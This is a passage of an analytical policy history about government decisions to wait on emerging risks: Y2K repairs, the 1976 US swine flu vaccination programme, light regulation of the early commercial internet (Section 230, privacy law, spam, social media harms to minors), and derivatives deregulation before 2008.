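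For most of those other systems, waiting was reasonable. Everyone knew the date, so organisations could keep extra staff on duty, print records beforehand and prepare to work by hand. A failure in one shop's accounts did not usually spread to the next shop, and a programmer could correct the fault or set the clock back. Anderson also drew evidence from the Irish Republican Army's bombings in London in the 1990s. The Bishopsgate bomb destroyed the computer systems of hundreds of firms without notice, yet he knew of no report that any of them had gone out of business.

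In terms of the earlier worked example, a shop had a small lock-in share and was almost certain to get the warning in time. Waiting also made the repair cheaper, whereas the example assumed that a late response costs the same as an early one. The lock-in share was much higher for a large bank because repairs took years. The US Department of Commerce gave another reason to treat some organisations differently. A shop that waited and then had its systems fail would mainly hurt itself, but a failed power or telephone network would hurt many people who had no say in the decision to wait.

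Fix on failure would have been riskier if everyone had adopted it. Small firms could find help in January partly because large organisations had already finished most of their repairs. If banks, utilities and governments had all needed programmers at the same time, a corner shop might have waited a long time. The timing of the failures would have eased the shortage, since experts expected only about 5 percent of them in the first few days of January, but the natural experiment did not include a world in which nobody prepared.

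Governments could have learned during 1999 that most users were safe. Programs that handle future dates run into the problem before 2000, and shops had already had trouble with credit cards that expired after 1999. Card companies had fixed this by April 1999 (Minehan, 1999). The consultancy Gartner estimated that about a third of all failures would occur in 1999. Quiggin argued that if this was right and none of those failures had disabled a critical system, there was little reason to expect disaster in 2000.

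Quiggin's argument works for accounting programs but less well for the controls in a power station, which may use only the current date. In early 1999 analysts still expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips to fail, and they cut the forecast to 0.001 percent only after tests in the last quarter of the year. Nearly all the chips in power stations turned out to be harmless, but given what was known in 1998, checking them was a sensible precaution, unlike checking office microwaves.

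Quiggin blames much of the excess on incentives. A manager who recommended waiting would gain little if it saved money, but could be fired or held liable if a system failed. A manager who fixed everything could always credit the repairs for a quiet January, thanks to the prevention paradox. Koskinen made a similar point in defence of the spending, observing that no executive could have excused a major failure by pointing to the money saved. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and its government accounted for the programme in a 17-page report that did not compare costs with benefits.

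Earlier action would have helped most when organisations were buying or writing new software. Anderson's bank could have demanded four-digit years in 1986, before it made thousands of changes to a program that used two. By the time politicians took an interest in the late 1990s, it was too late to make every system safe cheaply, and governments could do more good by sharing test results than by urging every small firm to hunt for faults. The US Food and Drug Administration put information about medical devices on a website. Britain's Medical Devices Agency refused to do the same because it could not verify manufacturers' claims, so hundreds of British hospitals, medical schools and research institutes each had to write to the same suppliers.

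## The American swine flu vaccination of 1976

In 1976 the United States set out to vaccinate its whole population against a flu pandemic that never came. The warning behind the programme was one of only four that Hansen and colleagues judged to be genuine false alarms. A new health secretary, Joseph Califano, later asked the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg, both Harvard professors, what his department could learn from the programme. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) reconstructed the decision from official files and interviews with the people who made it. They found that the government could have made the vaccine without committing itself to using it, and that senior officials hardly considered this option.

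### Fort Dix and the memory of 1918

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an army training centre in New Jersey, fell ill with respiratory infections. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Many of the sick men had Victoria flu, the usual strain at the time, but on 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found swine flu in four samples, including the dead man's. Investigators eventually confirmed thirteen cases. Blood tests suggested that many more recruits had been infected and recovered, up to 500 according to Neustadt and Fineberg. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), by David Sencer, the CDC's director in 1976, and Donald Millar, who managed its part of the programme, gives a figure of more than 200. Nobody found the virus spreading between people anywhere else.

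The experts had reasons to worry. The virus had passed from person to person, and almost nobody under 50 had antibodies to it. Its surface proteins differed from those of the current human strain, and leading specialists assumed that a pandemic always followed such a change. It also resembled the virus they blamed for the 1918 pandemic. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* puts the American death toll from that pandemic at about 546,000, with the most deaths among young, healthy people. But doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often followed flu, and swine flu had been mild when people last caught it in the 1920s. No laboratory test could show how deadly the new strain was.

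By coincidence, the virologist Edwin Kilbourne warned in the *New York Times* on 13 February that flu pandemics came every eleven years and that the next was due soon. He based the cycle on three outbreaks, in 1946, 1957 and 1968. Neustadt and Fineberg cite a review of the previous 250 years in which the gaps between definite pandemics ranged from 10 to 49 years.

### From a small chance to a national programme

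The CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but nobody gave a number at the meeting. Dowdle, who then headed the CDC's virology laboratory, writes in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006) that nobody there equated the virus with that of 1918. The advisers agreed that companies should make a vaccine and that the government should plan how to give it to people, but they did not settle whether to vaccinate people if no more cases appeared.

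Sencer settled it three days later in a nine-page memo written for the president. It offered four options:

- do nothing;
- have companies make enough vaccine for everyone, buy some of it, and encourage people to get it through their usual doctors;
- run a federal and state vaccination programme;
- run the same programme with private doctors included.

Sencer recommended the last option, which would cost $134 million and aim to vaccinate 213 million people in three months. His memo called widespread swine flu a "strong possibility" and the decision "go or no go". The decision was due in about two weeks because manufacturers needed to order the eggs in which they grow vaccine. The options did not include making the vaccine and holding it in reserve.

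Officials described the danger in stronger terms as the warning moved up the government. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". A repeat of the 1918 pandemic would have required the virus both to spread and to be exceptionally deadly. An adviser who gave each of these a 2 percent chance would have put the chance of both at 1 in 2,500. Even at 20 percent each, it would have been 1 in 25.

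President Gerald Ford heard only that the probability was "unknown". On 24 March he met a group of scientists that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, rivals who had each developed a polio vaccine. Ford asked for a show of hands, and everyone supported the programme. He asked for objections and got a long silence, then offered to hear any doubts in private. One expert later regretted not telling him to hold off on vaccination until the threat was real. Ford then went straight to the press room, with Salk and Sabin beside him, and asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

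### Why officials rejected a stockpile

Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the advisory committee, wanted to make the vaccine and watch for the disease. At the March meeting he asked at what point the government would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. A *New York Times* reporter who was there remembered nobody answering. Alexander thought doctors should be cautious about putting foreign material into 200 million bodies. In April he wrote to Sencer that the country should produce the vaccine but use it only if swine flu broke out again. By June Sabin had come to a similar view, and he proposed training local volunteers who could vaccinate a whole area in a day or two.

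The CDC's main objection was that the virus could spread faster than people could be vaccinated. The vaccine took two weeks to give protection, while the virus made people ill within days and could cross the country by plane, which officials called "jet spread". CDC staff expected a pandemic strain to be widespread in less than two months, but most vaccination programmes would take two or three months. This was a serious argument, but the staff study behind it assumed that emergency clinics would close on Sundays and would have to recruit and train many of their workers after the outbreak began.

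Officials also expected more blame for doing too little than for doing too much, like the managers who paid for unnecessary Y2K repairs. John Seal of the National Institutes of Health recalled that he or a colleague warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat "in the refrigerator". Mathews believed that no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the odds had seemed too low to bother. At the White House, Paul O'Neill saw no reason to make a busy president decide twice. Another aide called Sencer's memo "a gun to our head", expecting it to leak if Ford rejected it.

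By June, state health officials were also objecting that their plans were too far along to change. Some governments had kept more options open. Britain planned to vaccinate only high-risk groups and kept a small stockpile. New York City took the federal money and drew up a plan, but put off a big campaign until there were signs of a pandemic.

### Forty million vaccinations and no pandemic

In trials in the spring, a single dose of one type of vaccine failed to protect children, and a single dose of the other gave many of them sore arms or fevers. Children needed two doses, and by November there was enough suitable vaccine for only about one in twelve.

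Insurers then refused to cover the manufacturers, who refused to bottle the vaccine. By late July the country had a stockpile of about 100 million doses, but they were still in vats and could not be used quickly. Congress showed little interest in helping until a mysterious pneumonia, later called Legionnaires' disease, killed people in Pennsylvania. For four days it looked as if it might be swine flu. Congress then passed a law under which people injured by the vaccine would claim against the federal government instead of the manufacturers. Vaccination began on 1 October.

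More than 40 million civilians got the vaccine in the next eleven weeks, twice as many as in any previous flu season. Only a few people caught swine flu, nearly all of them from pigs.

In November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that causes paralysis. Most patients recover, but 10 to 20 percent are permanently disabled and about 4 percent die within a year, according to *Simulation Study of the Effect of Influenza and Influenza Vaccination on Risk*. More cases followed, and the government suspended the programme on 16 December. The CDC's advisers later estimated that the vaccine had caused one extra case for every 100,000 to 200,000 people vaccinated, and Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of death at one in two million. For 40 million people, that means 200 to 400 extra cases and about 20 deaths. (Most later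 studies of other flu vaccines found little or no increase in risk, according to *Interpretation of vaccine associated neurological adverse events*.)

Sencer and Millar point out that if swine flu had been spreading, the benefit of the vaccine would have far outweighed this risk. But it wasn't spreading, so even a rare side effect was enough to end the programme. The suspension also halted vaccination against Victoria flu, because manufacturers had mixed the two vaccines together. High-risk patients could not get either until February 1977, after Victoria flu had broken out in a Florida nursing home.

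The programme damaged the CDC's reputation, and Sencer lost his job. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency that journalists trusted. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* describes lasting effects on people's willingness to seek vaccination. Neustadt and Fineberg, however, thought the overall effect on the general public was small and might even prove positive, because millions of people may have heard of flu vaccination for the first time.

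### Separate decisions and evidence that could change them

Neustadt and Fineberg's first major criticism was that Sencer had combined several decisions and given them all the deadline for ordering eggs. Only the order was urgent in March. The government could have ordered the vaccine and planned the campaign in the spring, then decided whether to start vaccinating when the doses were ready. Waiting until then would have caused no deaths, because nobody could be vaccinated any earlier. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the lock-in share for this part of the delay was zero.

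Their other major criticism was that nobody had said what evidence would change the plan. In July Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the government's top health official under Mathews, whether anything had changed since March. Cooper replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. This was accurate, but most specialists thought the odds were falling every week. If Cooper had told Ford in March that the chance was, say, 10 percent, Ford could have asked for a new estimate in July and compared the two.

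Neustadt and Fineberg would have preferred advisers to state probabilities, because two people who give different numbers have to explain why. They expected doctors to resist, so they suggested a version of Alexander's question instead. Before a programme starts, its advocates should say what evidence would make them change course, when they would do so, and what they would do instead. A stockpile policy could then have included a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a stated size.

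Congress's auditors had recommended reviewing such programmes at set points. Neustadt and Fineberg agreed but thought a review would achieve little unless officials had first written down their assumptions. Two of the officials' assumptions in March were that one dose per person would be enough and that they would not need a new liability law. Both had proved wrong by the end of June, and a written list would have made it harder to carry on as if nothing had changed.

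### Was the decision reasonable at the time?

Some of the people involved still defended the programme thirty years later. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, Kilbourne (2006) stood by his call for immediate vaccination instead of a stockpile, arguing that it was based on the available science. The odds of a pandemic that experts gave privately support at least the order for the vaccine. A 2 percent chance was enough to justify it, and a stockpile would have needed the same vaccine, which accounted for $100 million of the $134 million budget.

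A rough calculation suggests that early injections were also defensible in March. Suppose a pandemic would have been about as deadly as that of 1957, which killed more than 60,000 Americans. If half the population had taken a vaccine that prevented 70 percent of deaths, vaccinating them in time would have saved about 21,000 lives. Suppose waiting for a second outbreak would have saved half as many. Waiting would then have led to 10,500 more deaths in a pandemic, or an average of 210 more if the chance of a pandemic was 2 percent and 2,100 more if it was 20 percent. Vaccinating half the population would have caused about 50 deaths from Guillain–Barré syndrome. Counting only deaths, waiting was better only if the chance of a pandemic was less than about 0.5 percent, which is below the experts' range.

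The calculation leaves out the possibility of another 1918, which would favour vaccinating early. It also leaves out non-fatal paralysis, lost trust and the staff diverted from other vaccination programmes, which would favour waiting. In March nobody knew the risk of Guillain–Barré syndrome, though the CDC's head of surveillance expected some neurological complications. By the time vaccination began in October, there had been no other outbreak for eight months, a period that included the southern hemisphere's winter. The chance of a pandemic may well have fallen below 0.5 percent by then, but the government had no estimate of it. The judgement in March is therefore much easier to defend than going ahead in October without making a new one.

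A stockpile would still have been a gamble. The most confident state officials said they could have vaccinated everyone within reach in six weeks. The last people vaccinated would have needed two more weeks to become immune, and the CDC expected the virus to spread across the country in about eight weeks. The first cities hit would have had almost no protection, and few children anywhere could have had the two doses they needed. Even the real programme, with months to prepare, never vaccinated more than 6.4 million people in a week, though it might have gone faster if people had been frightened. Alexander accepted that a first wave might kill people before the vaccine reached them. He expected a stockpile to help mainly against later waves, since the deadliest wave of 1918 had followed a milder one.

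## The American decision not to regulate the early commercial internet

In the 1990s the American government deliberately left most of the commercial internet unregulated, and it published its reasons. The network had begun as a government research project, and companies started selling to the public over it only in the early 1990s. Officials then had to decide whether websites should face rules like those for broadcasters and telephone companies. Congress settled part of this question in a 1996 law, and the White House addressed the rest in a policy paper the next year. On privacy, the White House promised to reconsider if its approach failed, a commitment nobody had made before the swine flu programme.

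### A liability shield and five principles

In 1995 a New York court ruled that a brokerage could sue the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's accusations of fraud, because Prodigy screened its message boards. Four years earlier another court had found a rival, CompuServe, not liable for content it did not screen. The safest course for a service was therefore not to screen what its users posted. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) to remove that incentive.

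Under Section 230, an online service does not count as the "publisher or speaker" of what somebody else posts. This prevents most civil suits over other people's words, according to *Section 230* (2023), an explainer from the digital rights group EFF. Exceptions to the protection include federal criminal law and copyright law. The official text on govinfo lists encouraging filtering among the law's aims, and a second clause protects services that remove material in good faith.

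Courts read Section 230 broadly. In 1995 someone posted fake advertisements on AOL for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. He received abusive calls about every two minutes. In 1997 an appeals court held that Section 230 barred him from suing AOL, even though he had told the company about the posts. Section 230 was an intervention in the industry's favour, because it removed part of the defamation and negligence law that would have stayed in force had the government done nothing. It later made harm harder to correct through the courts.

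In July 1997 the White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which set out five principles:

1. The private sector should lead.
2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce.
3. Where government has to be involved, it should provide a predictable, minimal and simple legal environment.
4. Governments should recognise the internet's unique qualities, and not assume that rules for telephones and broadcasting fit it.
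5. The same principles should apply across borders.

The government held back mainly because business models were changing so fast that rules would probably be "outmoded by the time they are finally enacted". President Clinton told the heads of federal agencies to follow the Framework's principles, according to the *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997). Ira Magaziner, the adviser who led the work, called the Framework a commitment by government not to act, as a law firm reported in *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997).

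Parts of the Framework were closer to watching and waiting. For electronic payments, the White House preferred to monitor experiments case by case and conceded that self-regulation might not be enough in the long run. For privacy, it backed self-regulation but promised to "reevaluate this policy" if that did not protect people. It did not say when it would do so or how it would judge whether self-regulation had failed.

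Meanwhile, Congress passed several internet laws. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) protected sites from copyright claims only if they took down infringing material when its owner complained. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (1998) required parental consent before a site collected data from children under 13. The Internet Tax Freedom Act (1998) barred new taxes on internet access for three years. The administration also kept export controls on strong encryption, though it loosened them. Older federal rules had helped the internet spread by making telephone companies let customers attach modems and by keeping the charges for reaching an internet provider low.

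### Permissionless innovation and the comparison with Europe

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours free markets, argued from this history that governments should allow experiments with new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, and should deal with problems as they arise. Engineers had used "permissionless innovation" more narrowly, to mean that anyone can launch a service on a network without asking its operator. Thierer credits Section 230 and the Framework with the rise of the American internet industry, and contrasts the United States with Europe, which regulated more and produced few companies of comparable size.

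The legal scholar Anupam Chander made a similar argument in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014). The argument is most convincing for sites built on users' posts. A review site that had to defend every angry comment about a restaurant in court might never have opened. There is also good evidence that privacy rules harm online businesses. Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker found in 2011 that after European countries restricted the use of browsing data, banner ads there became about 65 percent less effective at raising people's stated intention to buy. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's 2018 privacy law, drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and halved the rate at which new ones appeared.

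These studies show that some rules reduced some business, but they do not show that rules explain why Google is American. The timing does not fit that explanation well. Amazon, Yahoo and eBay were all running before Section 230 passed. The European Union adopted its first data protection directive in 1995, but countries had until 1998 to put it into national law, and France took until 2004. In 2000 the Union also gave websites a liability shield, which protected them until they knew about illegal material. This shield was weaker than Section 230, but it did not require websites to get permission to operate.

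Europe differed from the United States in other ways that mattered at least as much. The United States had several times as much venture capital. A new American site could reach a whole continent in one language, while the European Union of the late 1990s had eleven official languages and separate national rules for payments, tax and consumer protection. In 2000, according to the International Telecommunication Union, 43 percent of Americans were online, compared with 30 percent of Germans and 14 percent of the French. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, argued in 2024 that fragmented markets, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting foreign talent explain Europe's lag better than digital regulation does. China also fits Thierer's argument poorly, since Alibaba and Tencent grew under heavy censorship, with a huge home market and little foreign competition.

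Restraint probably helped, and Section 230 probably helped most. But the two places differed in so many respects that comparing them can't show how much restraint helped.

### Email spam

Spam is good evidence that private firms can contain an internet problem. Congress estimated in 2003 that it had risen from 7 percent of email traffic in 2001 to more than half. Two security companies published later estimates, with Symantec putting it at almost 90 percent in 2010 and Kaspersky at about 47 percent in 2024. Spam is still a large share of email traffic, but most people who use a large email service now see little of it. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam.

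Filters were the main reason less spam reached users. In August 2002 the programmer Paul Graham described a simple filter that learns from a user's own mail by counting how often each word appears in spam and in wanted messages. It then combines the evidence from the most informative words in a new message. If two words each indicate a 95 percent chance of spam, and the filter treats them as independent and starts from even odds, the combined probability is 99.7 percent. In Graham's tests, the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no wanted mail. Email providers added shared lists of known spammers and ways to check that a message came from its stated sender.

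The CAN-SPAM Act, which took effect in January 2004, banned false sender details and misleading subject lines, and required companies to stop emailing people who opted out. It also overrode a stricter California law that was about to take effect. The filtering company MX Logic found that only about 3 percent of the unsolicited commercial email it examined in 2004 complied. Spam's share of email traffic stayed high for years afterwards, because the worst senders hid their identities or worked abroad. The Act did give prosecutors and email providers stronger legal grounds to pursue spammers, some of whom went to prison.

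Private control of spam still depended on the law. In 2008 a federal court dismissed a bulk emailer's suit against the internet provider Comcast, citing Section 230's protection for filtering. In 2011 Microsoft got a court order to seize the servers behind Rustock, a network of hijacked computers, and the world's spam fell by about a third. The economists Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated in 2012 that spam still cost Americans almost $20 billion a year, about a hundred times what spammers and their clients earned worldwide.

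Email providers fought spam because it annoyed their customers and filled their servers. They had the same kind of motive as the streetcar companies that got rid of their horses.

### The privacy law that Congress did not pass

Websites that collected personal data had the opposite motive, because the data helped them sell advertising. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had been monitoring them since 1995. In its 1998 survey, 92 percent of commercial sites collected personal information, but only 14 percent disclosed anything about what they did with it. The agency asked Congress for a law to protect children, and Congress passed one within months. For adults, the FTC gave the industry more time to regulate itself in 1998 and again in 1999.

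The next survey persuaded a majority of the commissioners that the industry had had enough time to regulate itself. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) measured sites against four long-established practices: telling people what the site collects, giving them a choice about further uses, letting them see and correct their data, and keeping it secure. Among randomly sampled sites that collected personal data, only 20 percent followed all four even in part, compared with 42 percent of the busiest sites. The industry's main enforcement tool was a privacy seal for sites that accepted monitoring, and 8 percent of the random sample displayed one. The agency asked Congress for a law covering all consumer sites.

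The vote was 3–2. According to the FTC (2000), Commissioner Orson Swindle objected that self-regulation was making steady progress and that the majority had never weighed the costs of a law against its benefits. The later European studies suggest that his concern about costs was justified. The majority's economic case was also weak. The majority cited a forecast that privacy fears could cost shops up to $18 billion by 2002, out of projected online sales of $40 billion. Congress passed no law, yet the Census Bureau counted about $45 billion of online retail sales in 2002.

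Contrary to the forecast, people who worried about their privacy shopped anyway. This also undermines the case for self-regulation, which depended on customers punishing careless sites. Existing law gave sites little reason to improve either. The FTC could act against a site that broke its own privacy promises, so a site that promised nothing was fairly safe from the FTC.

CBS News reported at the time that it was unclear whether Congress was serious about internet rules. In October 2001 the agency's new chairman, Timothy Muris, withdrew the request, calling such a law premature and promising stricter enforcement of existing ones. The 1997 policy came close to a legitimate decision to wait, with public reasons, regular surveys and a stated condition for changing course. The surveys worked, in that the agency responsible for them reported after three years that the policy had failed. In the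 earlier worked example, a warning that the government does not act on counts as having come too late.

The United States still has no general federal privacy law. In 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a bill that would have created one, but the full House never voted on it. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) describes the latest attempt, a Republican bill called the SECURE Data Act. The bill would let people delete their data and opt out of targeted advertising, but it would override related state laws, and 22 states now have privacy laws. Members of both parties agree that the bill is friendly to business.

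### Interests that formed while the government waited

American spending on internet advertising rose from $267 million in 1996 to $4.6 billion in 1999, according to the FTC, and reached $259 billion in 2024, according to the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association. The 2024 figure is about thirty times the 1999 figure after inflation. Much of this advertising depends on knowing what people read, buy and search for, and news sites, app developers and small shops rely on it as well as the large platforms. A privacy law that would have changed a young industry's plans in 2000 would now cut into an established industry's income, much as Collingridge's dilemma suggests.

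The companies' political spending grew with their revenue. Facebook spent about $208,000 on federal lobbying in 2009, and its parent company, Meta, spent about $24 million in 2024, according to the campaign-finance group OpenSecrets. In 2021 Reuters reported that Amazon had killed or weakened privacy protections in more than three dozen bills across 25 states.

Political disagreements are also an obstacle to a federal privacy law. After California and other states passed their own laws, their representatives opposed any federal law that would weaken those laws, and the same dispute has since arisen over state AI laws. Democrats and Republicans also disagree about whether individuals should be able to sue. As federal inaction continued, more people had something to defend, including people who wanted strong privacy rules.

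In 1997, the White House wanted countries to agree quickly to keep the internet free of tariffs, "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs". It did not apply the same reasoning to companies that would come to depend on the absence of a rule.

It is unclear how much a privacy law in 2000 would have prevented. Europe had one and still ended up with the same American advertising platforms, partly because its regulators enforced it weakly. Consent is also a poor safeguard when people don't read the terms. At the 2026 hearing Representative Cliff Bentz, an Oregon Republican, admitted that he often scrolls through privacy policies and clicks "yes". The most useful part of the FTC's proposal was probably letting an agency write and update detailed rules, which would have made mistakes in the first version easier to correct.

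The technology has remained fairly easy to change. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and sites, and Meta expected to lose about $10 billion in revenue the next year as a result. But Apple could afford to do this because it sells phones. Companies also could not recall data they had already collected and passed on, including the records of up to 87 million Facebook users that reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

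### Social media and harm to minors

The 1998 children's law covers sites aimed at children under 13 and sites whose operators know a user is that young. Social media companies responded by banning users under 13 in their terms of service, and many children lied about their age. Teenagers had no comparable protection. When families sued over harm to their children, the companies invoked Section 230.

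Lawyers eventually got around it by suing over how the products were designed instead of over the posts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Both companies have appealed.

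The sums soon became much larger. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in March. In August the judge added $567 million and limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month. Later that month Meta settled with most of the other states. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports a $17 billion settlement with 47 states, while ABC News reports up to $18 billion and 48 states. Meta also agreed to new safety measures, but Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the terms were too weak.

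Two weeks before the settlement, a federal appeals court let about 2,400 suits go ahead without deciding whether Section 230 covers them (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*). The judges held that the law can be a defence against liability but does not give immunity from being sued (Law360, *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that small services will also find it harder to get suits dismissed early. This matters because a small forum may not be able to afford even a case it would win. Courts have also limited claims against platforms, as when a Californian appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts (Law360, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

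Congress has moved more slowly. In June 2026 the House passed a children's safety package 267 to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). The package left out a "duty of care", a legal obligation on platforms to take reasonable steps against harm to young users, which senators consider essential. In August a Senate committee unanimously approved its own bill (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*), and the two chambers then had to work out their differences.

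A verdict or settlement doesn't prove that social media harms teenagers in general. A National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population, though it could harm some of them. That uncertainty is an argument for liability over a blanket ban, because courts can look at one product and one injury at a time. But Instagram launched in 2010, and the first jury verdict came more than fifteen years later, when someone who was 12 at the launch would have been 27 or 28.

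Congress could have made Section 230's liability shield easier to revise by giving it an expiry date. The 1998 ban on internet access taxes had one, which forced later Congresses to reconsider it. An expiry date would not have guaranteed a change, however. Congress repeatedly renewed the tax ban and made it permanent in 2016, after internet providers and their customers had gone eighteen years without the tax.

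## The American decision not to regulate derivatives before 2008

While the Clinton administration was leaving the commercial internet mostly alone, it made a similar choice about derivatives, a much larger market that few voters had heard of. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or the price of oil. Some derivatives have standard terms and trade on exchanges. Over-the-counter derivatives are contracts that two parties negotiate privately.

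The most common kind of derivative is the interest rate swap. A company with a floating-rate loan might agree to pay a bank a fixed rate on $100 million and receive a floating rate. The $100 million is the contract's "notional amount", and it never changes hands. If the two rates differ by one percentage point, one side pays the other $1 million a year. Statistics on derivatives usually add up notional amounts, which makes the market look far bigger than the sums at risk.

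A credit default swap works like insurance on a debt. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays the buyer if the debt defaults. Suppose a firm with $50 million of its own money sells protection on $1 billion of mortgage securities for 0.1 percent a year. It earns $1 million a year as long as there are no defaults. If defaults then wipe out a fifth of the securities' value, it owes $200 million, which is four times what it has and two hundred years of fees. Many contracts also require the seller to hand over collateral as the market price falls. If the price fell 10 percent, the firm would have to hand over $100 million at once, even if no one had defaulted yet.

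Sellers of credit default swaps did not have to hold reserves against them, although an insurance company making the same promise in an insurance policy would have had to. Buyers did not need to own the debt that the swap covered.

### Brooksley Born's request for comment

Brooksley Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) from 1996 to 1999 and later sat on the commission that investigated the financial crisis. As Born (2011) recounts in *Deregulation*, American law once required most derivatives to trade on exchanges under the CFTC's supervision. In 1993 the agency exempted privately negotiated swaps between large institutions. Several big losses followed, including about $157 million at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In 1994 Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), warned that the failure of one large dealer could spread through the financial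 system and lead to a public bailout.

In May 1998 Born's agency, the CFTC, published *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, which asked whether dealers should have to register, hold capital, keep records or report their trades. The notional value of the main types of swap had grown two and a half times since the end of 1994, and less experienced customers were buying them. The agency wrote that it had "no preconceived result in mind" and would also consider evidence for loosening the rules. Existing exemptions stayed in force, and any new restriction would apply only to future contracts.

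The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued a joint statement the same day expressing "grave concerns". They doubted that the CFTC had jurisdiction and offered to seek legislation. The securities firms' trade association argued that Congress had reserved the question for itself (SIA 1998). InvestmentNews reported that James Leach, who chaired the House banking committee, warned against upsetting markets "in the guise of formal inquiries". Michael Greenberger, a senior official under Born, later recalled that the deputy treasury secretary, Lawrence Summers, had phoned Born to say that thirteen bankers in his office expected her plan to cause a financial crisis.

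The Treasury then proposed a law to stop the CFTC from making new rules. In *Testimony of Brooksley Born, Chairperson, Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (1998), she told the House that a similar bill would prevent her agency from acting even in a market emergency. Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve chairman, told Congress that summer that existing supervision of dealers was enough.

Two months later a hedge fund called Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. It had built up derivatives with a notional value of $1.25 trillion on less than $5 billion of capital. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York thought its failure would endanger the financial system, and persuaded fourteen of the firms that traded with it to put in about $3.6 billion.

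Congress passed the temporary bar on new CFTC rules a few weeks after the rescue, and it lasted until 30 March 1999. Senator Richard Lugar later told a Senate hearing that the near-collapse and Born's questions had prompted him and a House colleague to request a study of the market, in the hope of bringing it "certainty".

The President's Working Group on Financial Markets published the study, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act*, in 1999, after Born had left office. Summers, Greenspan, the SEC's chairman and Born's successor signed it, unanimously recommending that most financial swaps between large institutions be taken out of the CFTC's jurisdiction. Congress followed this general approach in December 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*.

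The 2000 Act also overrode state laws on gambling and "bucket shops" (firms that take bets on prices without buying anything), much as some federal proposals would override state AI laws. The SEC could still pursue fraud in swaps based on securities, but the Act barred it from requiring reports or records to prevent fraud.

### The reasons for restraint

Officials argued that swap traders could protect themselves. The CFTC's exemption covered banks, large companies, governments and individuals with more than $10 million, all of whom could investigate a trading partner before signing. Greenspan said in 1997 that "the self-interest of market participants generates private market regulation". The Working Group added that most dealers belonged to groups that bank or securities regulators already supervised. It also thought most swaps would be hard to use to manipulate prices, since a trader who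 wanted to move interest rates would have to move the vast market in government debt.

American Banker's *Regulators Would Leave OTC Derivatives Alone* reported that opponents of regulation also expected new rules to send an $80 trillion business to unregulated places overseas. This was plausible, because two banks can sign a contract in London as easily as in New York. But the risk stays in America if an American company guarantees the contract. The insurer American International Group (AIG) later ran much of its swap business from London, and the American government still had to rescue it.

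The best argument was that the CFTC, merely by asking how to regulate swaps, could make traders worry that trillions of dollars of contracts were unenforceable. Under American law, a futures contract traded outside an exchange was generally illegal. If a court decided that a swap was really a futures contract, the side that had lost money on it might claim that it owed nothing. The CFTC could remove this danger for most swaps by exempting them, but it could not exempt futures on individual company securities, which Congress had banned, so swaps based on shares or corporate debt were especially exposed. Born had promised to leave existing exemptions alone, but only Congress could settle the law.

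Congress therefore had a good reason to legislate, but it could have made the contracts enforceable without removing oversight. The Working Group itself recommended a separate clause to stop parties from escaping a contract just because the contract failed to meet the terms of an exemption. Congress could have combined that clause with a duty to report trades. Instead, it treated legal certainty and freedom from regulation as one decision, much as American officials in 1976 had treated making the swine flu vaccine and using it.

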